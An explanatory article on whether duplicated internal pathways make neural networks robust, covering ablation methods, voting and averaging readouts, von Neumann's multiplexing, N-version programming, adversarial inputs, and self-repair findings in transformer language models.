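# Redundant circuits and robustness: do duplicated internal pathways make neural networks stable?

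## What do redundancy and robustness mean inside a neural network?

Redundancy in an artificial neural network means that more than one part of the network carries the same information or can do the same job. Robustness means that the network's output changes little when something disturbs the network or its input. Trained networks contain considerable redundancy, and many keep working after researchers delete pieces of them, so redundancy may be what keeps the output stable. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) treats redundancy as an intrinsic property of the internal activity patterns of large networks and holds that it contributes to robustness.

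### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than modern neural networks. In the first half of the twentieth century, the psychologist Karl Lashley destroyed tissue throughout the cortex of rats and observed that functions survived. He concluded that all neurons are equivalent. *Degeneracy and natural selection*, a note on the website of the book *How Emotions Are Made*, argues that he was mistaken and had instead seen different neurons doing the same job.

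Engineers deliberately build in redundancy. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, describes redundant parts that replace failed ones or add output when demand rises, and he counts repeating a message over a noisy line as the same principle. He says such spare parts protect only against a very specific type of variation, the type that more of the same part can handle.

In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton and others developed the idea of distributed representation, in which a neural network stores each item as a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Losing one unit should therefore slightly degrade many items without erasing any.

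This history doesn't settle how much redundancy contributes to robustness. Even in biology, where the evidence includes large-scale gene deletions, Whitacre attributes much of the robustness to distributed mechanisms rather than pure duplication, and says the total contribution of different parts with overlapping functions is unknown.

### The parts of a network

A neural network computes its output in layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data, and after that the weights normally stay fixed.

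Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its result to. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. Some layers consist of ordinary units that process each position separately. Others consist of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between token positions. A final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

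Because attention heads add their outputs to the residual stream, several heads can write the same information into it, and another can write its negative. Each layer's output stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

One well-studied task illustrates most of the remaining terms. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The logit difference, or margin, is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and at that margin the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. The margin is more informative than the share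 of right answers because it can shrink a lot before any answer changes.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour, and a pathway is a chain of components that carries information to the output. In this circuit, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

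### Removing a part

To learn what part of a network contributes, researchers ablate it, which means they remove its contribution and run the rest of the network. Zero ablation does this by setting the part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the part's average output as a constant, and zero ablation removes that constant along with the information the part carries, which may be why Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method.

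They therefore used mean ablation, which replaces the part's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. Their reference sentences kept the grammar of the originals but contained three unrelated names. Averaged over these sentences, the output of a name-copying head still signals that a name belongs there, but no longer signals which name. Resample ablation instead substitutes the part's output on one other input. The network really produces this value, but it can carry evidence for a wrong answer.

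A measured loss therefore depends partly on what replaces the ablated component, and also on which other components are present. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) notes that ablating one component at a time can understate or overstate its role. A component will look unimportant when ablated alone if another component duplicates its work.

### Four kinds of redundancy

The simplest kind of redundancy is an identical copy. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, gives the example of a twin-engine boat. In a neural network, the equivalent is two units with the same incoming weights, which compute the same number on every input. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to select perfectly redundant modules, though they expect redundancy to be more likely within a narrow task than across everything a model does. According to 2022 work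 reviewed in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, however, wide networks do form near-copies, in groups of neurons whose activity differs only by small perturbations.

Different parts can also share a function. Biologists call this degeneracy. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define it as the ability of structurally different elements "to perform the same function or yield the same output". The genetic code is a standard example, since several codons specify the same amino acid. In the boat example, sails and oars are degenerate because both can move the boat. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two simulated nerve circuits that generate the same rhythm with quite different ion channels and synapses.

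GPT-2 small has two ways to register that "John" has occurred before. Its duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first. Its induction heads rely on an earlier head, which marks the word after the first "John" as having followed "John". The induction head at the second "John" then attends to the marked word. Both routes pass the position of the first "John" to the next heads.

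Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, distinguish redundancy, in which identical structures do the same job, from degeneracy, in which different structures do the same job but may give different outputs in other contexts. For example, a boat with two identical engines has redundancy, and adding oars gives it degeneracy, because bad fuel stops both engines but doesn't affect the oars. Machine-learning researchers generally use "redundancy" for both. Biologists also confuse the terms, and *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) finds cases of degeneracy labelled as redundancy wherever no formal framework distinguishes the two.

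In machine learning, "degeneracy" can also refer to different settings of a network's weights that achieve the same training loss. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes this sense from the existence of several valid circuits for one behaviour inside one network, and distinguishes both from compensation after an ablation. Finding two circuits that each reproduce a behaviour does not show whether one would compensate for the loss of the other in the running network.

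A dormant backup is a part that does little for a behaviour until other parts are gone. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads now copied the name to the output. They called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name mover heads". In the intact model, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers, and one of the others seemed to track the subjects of clauses. This kind of change in later components, which offsets part of the damage from an ablation, is called self-repair.

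Information can also be spread across units without any unit being a copy or a spare. Ay and Krakauer (2007), in *Geometric robustness theory and biological networks*, give an example with three binary units in which only the patterns 000, 011, 101 and 110 occur. If the four patterns are equally common, knowing the value of one unit does not help predict the value of either of the others. Yet any two units together determine the third, so the whole pattern can be recovered if one unit is lost.

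Trained models show a looser form of this. Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the effects of ablating its internal features alone, in pairs and in threes. If features carried separate information, the joint effect of removing several would equal the sum of their separate effects. The ratio of the joint effect to that sum was 0.74 for pairs from the same biological pathway and 0.59 for threes. The paper attributes these ratios to overlap, with each feature carrying a redundant copy of information spread over many features. But any measure of damage that levels off as damage accumulates would also produce such ratios, so they are suggestive but not conclusive.

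### Redundant information, dependent output

Even perfect redundancy of information does not guarantee a stable output. Suppose two units *a* and *b* both carry the same number *x*, and a later unit computes

*y* = 5*a* − 4*b*.

With both units present, *y* = 5*x* − 4*x* = *x*. Either unit alone contains enough information to recover *x*, but the later unit depends on both. Its output becomes −4*x* if *a* drops to zero and 5*x* if *b* does. Weights of ½ and ½ would have given the same output in the intact network, and removing one unit would only have halved it. Every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits the training data equally well, so training error alone does not favour the safer pair. A penalty on large weights, which many training methods include, does favour it.

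Whether redundant copies make a network robust also depends on the threshold of the unit that receives them. Suppose three units carry identical copies of a yes-or-no signal, with 1 for yes. A later unit that fires when their sum exceeds 0.5 still fires if only one copy survives. If its threshold is 2.5, losing any one copy stops it from firing. Wang and colleagues use a toy model like the low-threshold case, with two identical circuits joined by a logical OR, to show how a researcher could find one circuit and miss the other. If the same circuits were joined by AND, both would be necessary, though the information would be just as redundant.

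Ay and Krakauer distinguish two stages after part of a system is removed. At first, the system computes with its old weights on whatever inputs remain. It may then readjust those weights and come closer to its former function. Their measure of dependence assumes the best possible readjustment, so it measures whether the information survives. A language model's weights are not readjusted while it answers a question. If a researcher trains a new readout on the surviving units and recovers the right answer, that is evidence that the information survived, but it doesn't show what the network's own later layers would have done with it.

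The three-unit code protects the signal only if the readout can identify the missing unit. Zero ablation does not mark which unit was removed, because 0 is also a valid value. If the pattern is 101 and the first unit is set to zero, the readout receives 001, which matches no permitted pattern but is one change away from three of them. The readout could detect this error but not correct it. Three plain copies would allow correction, because a majority vote restores the signal when 111 becomes 011.

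### Robust to what, and by what measure?

A claim of robustness needs four things: an output, a perturbation, a size for the perturbation and a measure of change. Take the margin as the output. Write *m*(*x*) for the margin on input *x* in the undisturbed case and *m*(*x*, *δ*) for the margin under a perturbation *δ*. The damage is

*D*(*x*, *δ*) = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*, *δ*),

and the wrong name overtakes the right one when the damage exceeds the original margin. Average damage is the mean of *D* over inputs and over randomly drawn perturbations of a given size. Worst-case damage is the largest *D* that any perturbation within that size can cause. A network can have small average damage and large worst-case damage at once, if the harmful perturbations are rare enough that random draws seldom hit them.

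Ay and Krakauer also require that a part contributed something before it was removed, because removing a part the network never uses also changes nothing. They define robustness against a loss as the part's contribution before the loss minus the network's dependence on it afterwards. By this standard, deleting half of a network without harm is evidence of redundancy only if the deleted half was contributing something.

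Five perturbations come up repeatedly in research on neural networks.

| Perturbation | What changes | Usual measure of size |
|---|---|---|
| Removed parts | Units, heads or layers stop contributing | Number or share of parts |
| Internal noise | Random values add to the activity of units | Spread of the noise relative to normal activity |
| Faulty weights | Stored weights take wrong values, for instance after a memory error | Number of wrong weights or bits |
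| Corrupted inputs | Blur, static, typing errors or missing words | Severity of the corruption |
| Adversarial inputs | An attacker chooses the most damaging change within a limit | Largest permitted change to a pixel, or number of edited words |

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network err. The change is often so small that a person would not notice it or would not care. Unlike an ordinary corruption, it comes from a search for the network's weaknesses.

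These tests can give very different results, as the name-completion task shows. GPT-2 small lost only 5% of its margin when Wang and colleagues ablated the three heads that normally write the answer. They then used their knowledge of the circuit to design inputs that would mislead it. The model tells the two names apart by which one is repeated, so they inserted a natural sentence that repeated the correct name as well, such as "Mary had a good day." The average margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23, a loss of about 65%, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John", the wrong name, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause.

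The model's two routes for detecting repetition, the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads, both detect a name that has occurred before. A text that repeats both names therefore plausibly disrupts both routes at once, however redundant they are. Wang and colleagues do not claim to understand the failure fully. Their inserted sentence is a fairly large change by the standards of adversarial research, and they wrote it by hand, whereas an attacker would have searched for the most damaging one.

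The effect of removing parts of a network also depends on how those parts are chosen. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their 26-head circuit and from the full model to check whether the two responded alike. They stayed close when the heads were chosen at random or removed as whole classes. But a step-by-step search for the sets that would make the two differ most found some where their margins differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

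### A weak and a strong hypothesis

The proposal that redundancy makes networks robust thus contains at least two claims.

The weak hypothesis is that redundancy limits the damage from losing randomly chosen parts. It predicts that if two networks perform a task equally well but one has more redundancy of a specified kind, removing the same share of contributing parts at random from each will do less damage, on average, to the more redundant one.

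The strong hypothesis is that redundancy also limits worst-case damage. This is the most damage anyone can cause within a fixed limit, whether by choosing which parts to delete or by altering the input text or image.

Finding redundancy and robustness in the same network isn't enough to test either claim. Wider networks, for example, may have more near-copies and also differ from narrow ones in other ways that affect stability. The most direct test is to change the amount of redundancy and keep everything else as constant as possible.

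Evidence for the weak hypothesis does not support the strong one. Deleting a part at random usually leaves its counterparts untouched, but a change to the input enters the network before the pathways divide, so it reaches every pathway that uses the altered word or pixel. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one disturbance makes several supposedly separate pathways fail together.

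## When do extra copies make an output more stable?

The usual argument for redundancy has three premises: several pathways carry the signal, they fail separately, and the readout can use the ones that survive. The readout is the later part of the network that turns the pathways' signals into the output. If all three premises hold, a failure in one pathway leaves good signals in the others, and the output barely changes. A common cause of failure defeats redundancy because it violates the second premise.

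Any of these premises can be false while the others hold. A layer may have a hundred units but only one that carries the signal, so losing that unit destroys the output. All hundred units may carry the signal but stop working under the same disturbance. Or the readout may depend on every pathway, as it did for the unit that computed 5*a* − 4*b*.

### Averaging pathways with overlapping errors

Suppose *k* pathways each deliver the right value plus an error. The errors average zero over many trials, each has variance σ² (its average squared size), and any two have correlation *ρ*, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If the readout averages the pathways, the variance of its error is

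(1/*k*²)[*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)*ρ*σ²] = σ²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*).

Inside the square brackets, *k*σ² is the sum of the individual error variances, and the rest is the sum of the covariances over the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs of different errors. With eight pathways, the variance falls to 0.125σ² if the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 0.5625σ² if their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more pathways cannot bring the variance below 0.5σ², which two independent pathways would achieve. If the errors are identical, averaging does not reduce the variance at all.

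Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that pushes every pathway the same way on average. Losing a unit is such an error, because a lost unit can only take its contribution away. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) compares two extreme networks whose units crash independently with probability *p* and then output zero. In the first, *n* units contribute equally to the output, and in the second, a single unit produces all of it. Both networks lose a fraction *p* of the output on average, but the variance of the loss is about *p*/*n* in the first and about *p* in the second.

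Suppose each unit fails with probability *p* = 0.01, and compare a network that depends on one unit with a network that shares the work equally among *n* = 100. The first loses nothing in 99% of trials and its whole output in 1%. The second loses at least one unit in about 63% of trials, but rarely loses more than 3% of its output. The mean loss is 1% in both cases, so redundancy makes losses smaller and more frequent without changing their average. The weak hypothesis, that redundancy limits average damage from random removals, is therefore false if damage means the mean drop in the margin. If damage means the share of wrong answers, the hypothesis holds as long as the expected loss is well within the margin. When the expected loss exceeds the margin, the network that shares the work is nearly certain to fail, while the network that depends on one unit would often still answer correctly.

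In a network with several layers, each layer adds to the output's variance, and wider layers add less. If two layers are equally important and equally prone to crashes, putting 100 units in each gives a total variance proportional to 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02. Putting 190 units in one and 10 in the other gives about 0.105, five times as much. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a layer with too few neurons a single point of failure. In their experiments with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, variance fell as width increased, as predicted. However, they trained those networks with a penalty that made neighbouring neurons similar, so the experiments confirm that redundancy reduces variance when it is present, but not that ordinary training produces it.

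### What the readout does when a copy is lost

Extra copies can reduce the mean damage if the readout does something other than add or average them. Suppose three pathways carry copies of a signal that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An averaging readout adds the copies and divides by three, which keeps the output between 0 and 1. A saturating readout adds the copies but caps the total at 1. A voting readout outputs whichever value at least two copies have.

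| Readout | Signal is 1, all copies intact | Signal is 1, one copy drops to 0 | Signal is 1, two copies drop to 0 | Signal is 0, one copy wrongly gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Saturating | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The saturating readout gives the most protection against missing signals and the least against false ones, since a single false copy drives it to its maximum. Voting tolerates one fault of either kind but fails when two copies are lost. No readout is best against every fault, so anyone claiming that copies protect an output has to specify both the readout and the fault.

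A transformer's residual stream is a sum, so if no later component reacts, removing an attention head lowers the logit margin between the right and wrong answers by the amount that head was adding. Protection has to come from later components that respond nonlinearly, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Probabilities also change little when the margin is large, because softmax saturates. If removing a head cuts the margin between two names from 6 to 4, the right name's share of their combined probability falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. An ablation that removes a third of the margin can therefore look harmless when measured by probabilities.

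### Majority votes and shared causes

If three pathways fail independently with probability *p*, a majority vote fails when at least two of them do, which has probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Suppose three pathways fail independently, each with probability *p*, and the output is decided by majority vote. The vote fails with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.1 this is 0.028, so the vote fails about a quarter as often as a single pathway. Voting helps only when each pathway is right more often than not. At *p* = 0.6 the vote fails with probability 0.648, which is more often than a single pathway.

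Suppose a shared cause, with probability 0.02, can also disable all the pathways at once. The vote fails whenever the shared cause occurs, and otherwise fails with probability 0.028 as before, so the total failure probability is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.028, or about 0.047. Adding pathways reduces only the part that comes from separate failures. With nine pathways, that part drops below 0.001, but the total is still about 0.021. Beyond a handful of pathways, an engineer gains more by making the shared cause rarer than by adding pathways.

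John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956) analyses how well voting corrects errors when the parts that count the votes also make mistakes. His simplest scheme runs three copies of a machine and passes their outputs to a voting part. If each copy is wrong with probability *η* and the voting part errs with probability *ε*, the result is wrong with probability *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³). This can never be lower than *ε*, because the final voting part can always fail. Repeated voting keeps the error low only if *ε* is below 1/6. Above that, the probability of a wrong output approaches 1/2. The scheme also needs a very large number of parts, because the number roughly triples with each step of the computation. Von Neumann calculated that 160 steps would take somewhat more parts than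 there were thought to be electrons in the universe.

His better construction, multiplexing, replaces every wire with a bundle of many wires. A bundle means yes if at least 93% of its wires are on and no if at most 7% are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each logical operation works on whole bundles, combining one wire from each. Errors build up over successive operations, so a "restoring organ" reduces them after each one.

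One version of the restoring organ splits every wire into three, shuffles all the resulting wires and feeds them in threes into majority votes. If 10% of the wires start out wrong, about 2.8% are wrong after one pass and 0.23% after two, as long as the voting parts make no errors themselves. Without the shuffle, the error rate would stay at 10% despite the same number of copies and votes, because each vote would receive three copies of the same wire and return that wire's value, right or wrong.

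If each part errs once in 200 operations, von Neumann's formula gives a chance of malfunction per operation of about 3% for bundles of 1,000 wires and about 3 in 10 billion for bundles of 10,000. If the parts err more than about once in 93 operations, no bundle size is enough. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors.

These figures depend on errors staying independent. Von Neumann suggested a way of shuffling that he thought would keep them independent, but he did not prove it. He also called it unrealistic to assume that a part's error rate never depends on its inputs or its history. Warren McCulloch, an early theorist of neural networks, recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than real brains could be expected to have. Later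 theory still supports the need for repeated cleaning. Gács (1986) writes that information stored anywhere during an unreliable computation decays and so needs active maintenance.

Multiplexing protects against faults inside the machine but not against a wrong input. The restoring organ pushes a bundle towards the value most of its wires carry. If a bundle arrives with 90% of its wires wrong, one pass through the organ raises that to about 97%.

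### Separate programs with the same mistakes

Different parts with the same function might be safer than copies, since they need not share a defect. Software engineers have tested this idea with N-version programming, in which several programmers separately write a program to the same specification and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models have made programs cheap to produce.

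*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted into the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

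Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such inputs, so the observed number was about 100 standard deviations above that. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

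Some shared failures occurred because programmers made the same mistake. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision they had to use. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways they can do so. The affected versions came from both universities, so being taught at the same university does not explain the pattern. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and that people working separately tend to go wrong in the same places.

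Their counts also show that redundancy still helped. An average version failed on about 702 inputs in a million. If three of the 27 versions are picked at random, at least two fail together on about 37 inputs in a million, so voting would have been about 19 times as reliable as using one version. If the versions had failed independently, at least two of the three would have failed together on only about one input in a million, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30. A vote among all 27 versions would have been right every time, because no more than eight ever failed together.

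Knight and Leveson draw a similarly limited conclusion, that N-version programming can still work but may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. They add that the result might not extend to other programs. Proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for systems that must almost never fail, because joint failures rare enough to be acceptable are too rare to count in a test.

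The type of fault explains much of the difference between hardware and software. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that failures from physical wear are generally accepted to be independent, which is why spare hardware works so well, but that design faults are not necessarily independent. Hardware can have design faults too, and Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Deleting random units from a neural network is like wear, while giving it an unusual input is more like testing its design, since all the pathways may have learned the same mistake from the same training data.

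### The most damaging set of lost neurons

Tolerance of random failures is weak evidence that a network can withstand an attacker who chooses what to remove. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) begin their analysis of this case in *When Neurons Fail* by asking why any network would tolerate failures, since its designers could have left out neurons whose loss doesn't affect the result. They answer that designers don't know the smallest adequate network, so they build a larger one, which is usually more accurate than it needs to be. Failures can reduce accuracy by that margin before the network becomes inadequate.

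Suppose a network with one layer must stay within *ε* of the right output, and the intact network stays within a smaller distance *ε*′. Each neuron's activity lies between 0 and 1, and the output is a weighted sum of these activities. Removing a neuron can then change the output by at most the size of its weight. If *w* is the largest weight, the network survives the loss of any *N* neurons as long as

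*N* ≤ (*ε* − *ε*′)/*w*.

The paper calls this bound tight, meaning no larger number of lost neurons is safe in general. An attacker can reach the bound by removing the neurons with the largest weights, on an input where those neurons are almost fully active and the intact network already errs in the direction that the removal shifts the output. The proof assumes such an input exists, so a particular network may tolerate more losses than the bound guarantees.

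By the formula, a network with *ε* = 0.10, *ε*′ = 0.02 and a largest weight of 0.04 survives the loss of any two neurons. Replacing every neuron with ten identical copies, each with a tenth of the original weight, leaves the output unchanged and lets the network survive the loss of any 20. But the network also has ten times as many neurons, so the share it can lose is the same. Copies therefore protect against an attacker who can delete a fixed number of neurons, but not against one who can delete a fixed percentage.

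In deeper networks, an error can grow or shrink on its way to the output. At each later layer, the worst-case bound multiplies the error by the number of working neurons, the largest weight and the steepest slope of the neurons' response. For example, one faulty neuron might feed a layer of 100 working neurons with a slope of 1. If all weights are at most 0.01, the largest possible effect on the output is 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01. If the weights can reach 0.05, the largest possible effect is 0.25. Working neurons after the fault pass the error on, so having many of them helps only if their weights are small.

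Some faulty neurons send wrong values instead of sending nothing. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that if there is no limit on the value a neuron can send, no network of their type can tolerate even one such neuron, because the output is a plain sum and a large enough value outweighs everything else. El-Mhamdi and colleagues run several copies of a whole network and take the median of their outputs, because a median would ignore the outlier. If each copy has less than a one-in-three chance of too large an error, the chance that the median's error is too large falls exponentially with the number of copies. This again requires the copies to fail independently.

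Formulas like these are useful because it is impossible to test every combination of failures. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) gives the example of a satellite chip with 150 neurons that loses 50 of them to radiation over ten years. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to choose the 50, and a full test would try each one on every input. The paper adapts the worst-case formula to average damage by replacing the largest weight with the average weight, and finds that networks with small, evenly spread weights are the most robust.

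El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also bound the effect of a small error in every neuron at once, such as the rounding error from cheaper hardware. In a single layer of *N* neurons whose output weights are all 1/*N*, an error of *λ* in one neuron changes the output by *λ*/*N*, which shrinks as neurons are added. An error of *λ* in every neuron can change the output by *λ*, regardless of *N*. An altered input can also cause errors in every neuron at once.

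### An attack on the input

A linear example shows when extra pathways help against an attacker who alters the input. Suppose each input *x* is a list of numbers, and its correct label depends on whether *s*·*x* is positive or negative. Here *s* is a fixed direction of length 1, and *s*·*x* is the sum of the products of matching entries in *s* and *x*. Let *m* be the absolute value of *s*·*x*. Pathway *j* scores the input with weights *s* + *n*ⱼ. Each *n*ⱼ has length 3 and is at right angles to *s*, to all the data and to the *n* of every other pathway.

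On real data, *n*ⱼ·*x* is zero, so every pathway gives exactly the right score, and the training error is the same with or without *n*ⱼ. But an attacker can change the input in directions that never occur in the data.

For a pathway with weights *w*, the smallest change that brings the score to zero has length *m*/|*w*| and points either along *w* or directly opposite to it. A slightly larger change in the same direction flips the label.

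- One pathway has weights of length √(1 + 9) = √10, so a change of length 0.32*m* is enough.
- Nine identical copies average to the same weights, so 0.32*m* is still enough. Adding the copies instead of averaging them makes the score and the weights nine times as large, and the ratio stays the same.
- Nine different pathways average to *s* + (*n*₁ + … + *n*₉)/9. The second part has squared length (9 × 9)/81 = 1, so the weights have length √2 and the attacker needs a change of length 0.71*m*.

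With nine different pathways, the attacker thus needs a change √5, or about 2.2, times as large as with one, whereas nine copies of the same pathway make no difference. The single pathway is fragile because nine tenths of the effect of the best attack comes through *n*ⱼ, which is unrelated to the label. Averaging different pathways shrinks these irrelevant parts and leaves *s* intact. Even with unlimited pathways, the attacker never needs a change longer than *m*, because a change of that length along *s* removes the real evidence for the label.

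The formula for averaging errors applies here too. If each pair of irrelevant parts has correlation *ρ* (the cosine of the angle between them), their average has squared length 9(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*). At *ρ* = 0.5, the necessary change is only about 1.3 times as large with nine pathways as with one. The benefit therefore depends on how different the pathways' weaknesses are. Networks trained on the same data may well have similar weaknesses, and experiments on ensembles, which combine several networks, measure how similar they are.

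A majority vote does worse than an average in this example. The attacker only has to flip five of the nine pathways and can ignore the irrelevant parts of the other four. A change of length *m*/√(1 + 9/5), or about 0.60*m*, is enough, compared with 0.71*m* for the average. Voting was the better readout when one copy gave a false value, but here the attacker can choose which pathways to flip.

Ablation would not distinguish the network with nine copies from the one with nine different pathways, even though one can withstand an input change more than twice as large as the other. On real data, removing any pathway from either network takes away exactly one ninth of the original score, and the label stays correct until all nine are gone.

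## What happens when the attention heads behind a behaviour are removed?

The most direct way to test whether trained networks contain pathways that compensate for one another is to remove the attention heads responsible for a behaviour and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This line of work began with the name-completion task in GPT-2 small.

### Removing the heads that write the answer

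A head can help with this task by adding to a name's score directly or by changing what later heads do. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced what one head sent to the final scores with that head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names. The other attention heads kept their original outputs. The resulting change in the margin measures the head's direct effect.

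Three heads in the last few layers, called name movers, had large positive direct effects. On average they gave 59% of their attention to the right name. Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and guess that they help the model hedge, so that its loss is lower when it is wrong.

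Given this evidence, ablating the three name movers should have reduced the margin by far more than 5%. Wang and colleagues found the eight backup heads by repeating path patching on the ablated model and picking the heads with the largest direct effects. In the intact model, two of the eight copied both names about equally and another mainly copied the wrong one, so at least some of the eight had to behave differently after the ablation to help.

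The backups are also easy to miss when the model is intact. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit that left out both the backups and the negative name movers. Its average margin was within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of their complete 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. The smaller circuit stopped matching the full model only when they removed heads from both. The full model then kept much more of its margin than the smaller circuit did.

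### One layer makes up for another

Wang and colleagues did not know whether the effect existed outside their one task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and ablated whole attention layers instead of single heads.

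McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is the amount that the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is the fall in that logit after resample ablation, which replaces the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes what the layer writes and may also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

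To find out why a layer's direct effect differed from the total effect of removing it, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and measured the direct effects of all the others again. In one example they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, and the heads of layer 20 then contributed considerably more to the answer. The other attention layers hardly changed, while some later feedforward layers reduced the answer's logit less than they had before. The researchers named this compensation after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one, though they note that the compensation is only partial. They call the individual examples largely anecdotal, but the mismatch between direct and total effects appeared across the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues had suspected that such compensation was caused by dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but this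 model was trained without it.

Layer 20 may have restored only layer 18's lost contribution to the answer's logit, or it may also have supplied later layers with information they would otherwise have received from layer 18. McGrath and colleagues say that finding out which would require ablating several layers at once. The difference matters for robustness because a layer that restores one logit on one kind of prompt may not replace the lost layer's other functions.

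### How much of the loss comes back

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the search to single heads and ordinary text. They used resample ablation and compared the logit of the correct next token before and after. If the substitute output adds almost nothing to that logit, which is usual when it comes from unrelated text, then

change in logit = −direct effect + self-repair.

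Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then 0.3 (−0.2 = −0.5 + 0.3), which replaces 60% of the head's contribution. If the ablation had lowered the logit by 0.7, self-repair would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call that case downstream breakage, because the later parts of the model have become worse at the task.

The measure is a net figure, so it also comes to 0.3 if some later components restore 0.5 and others lose 0.2 because their input is now unusual. It does not identify which components did the restoring.

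Rushing and Nanda applied it to Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training data, and then to models of other sizes and families. Any one head matters on few tokens, so they averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. This included heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention heads or ordinary units after them. Part of the repair there must therefore come from something other than a backup component, and they trace it to the step that rescales the residual stream before the output.

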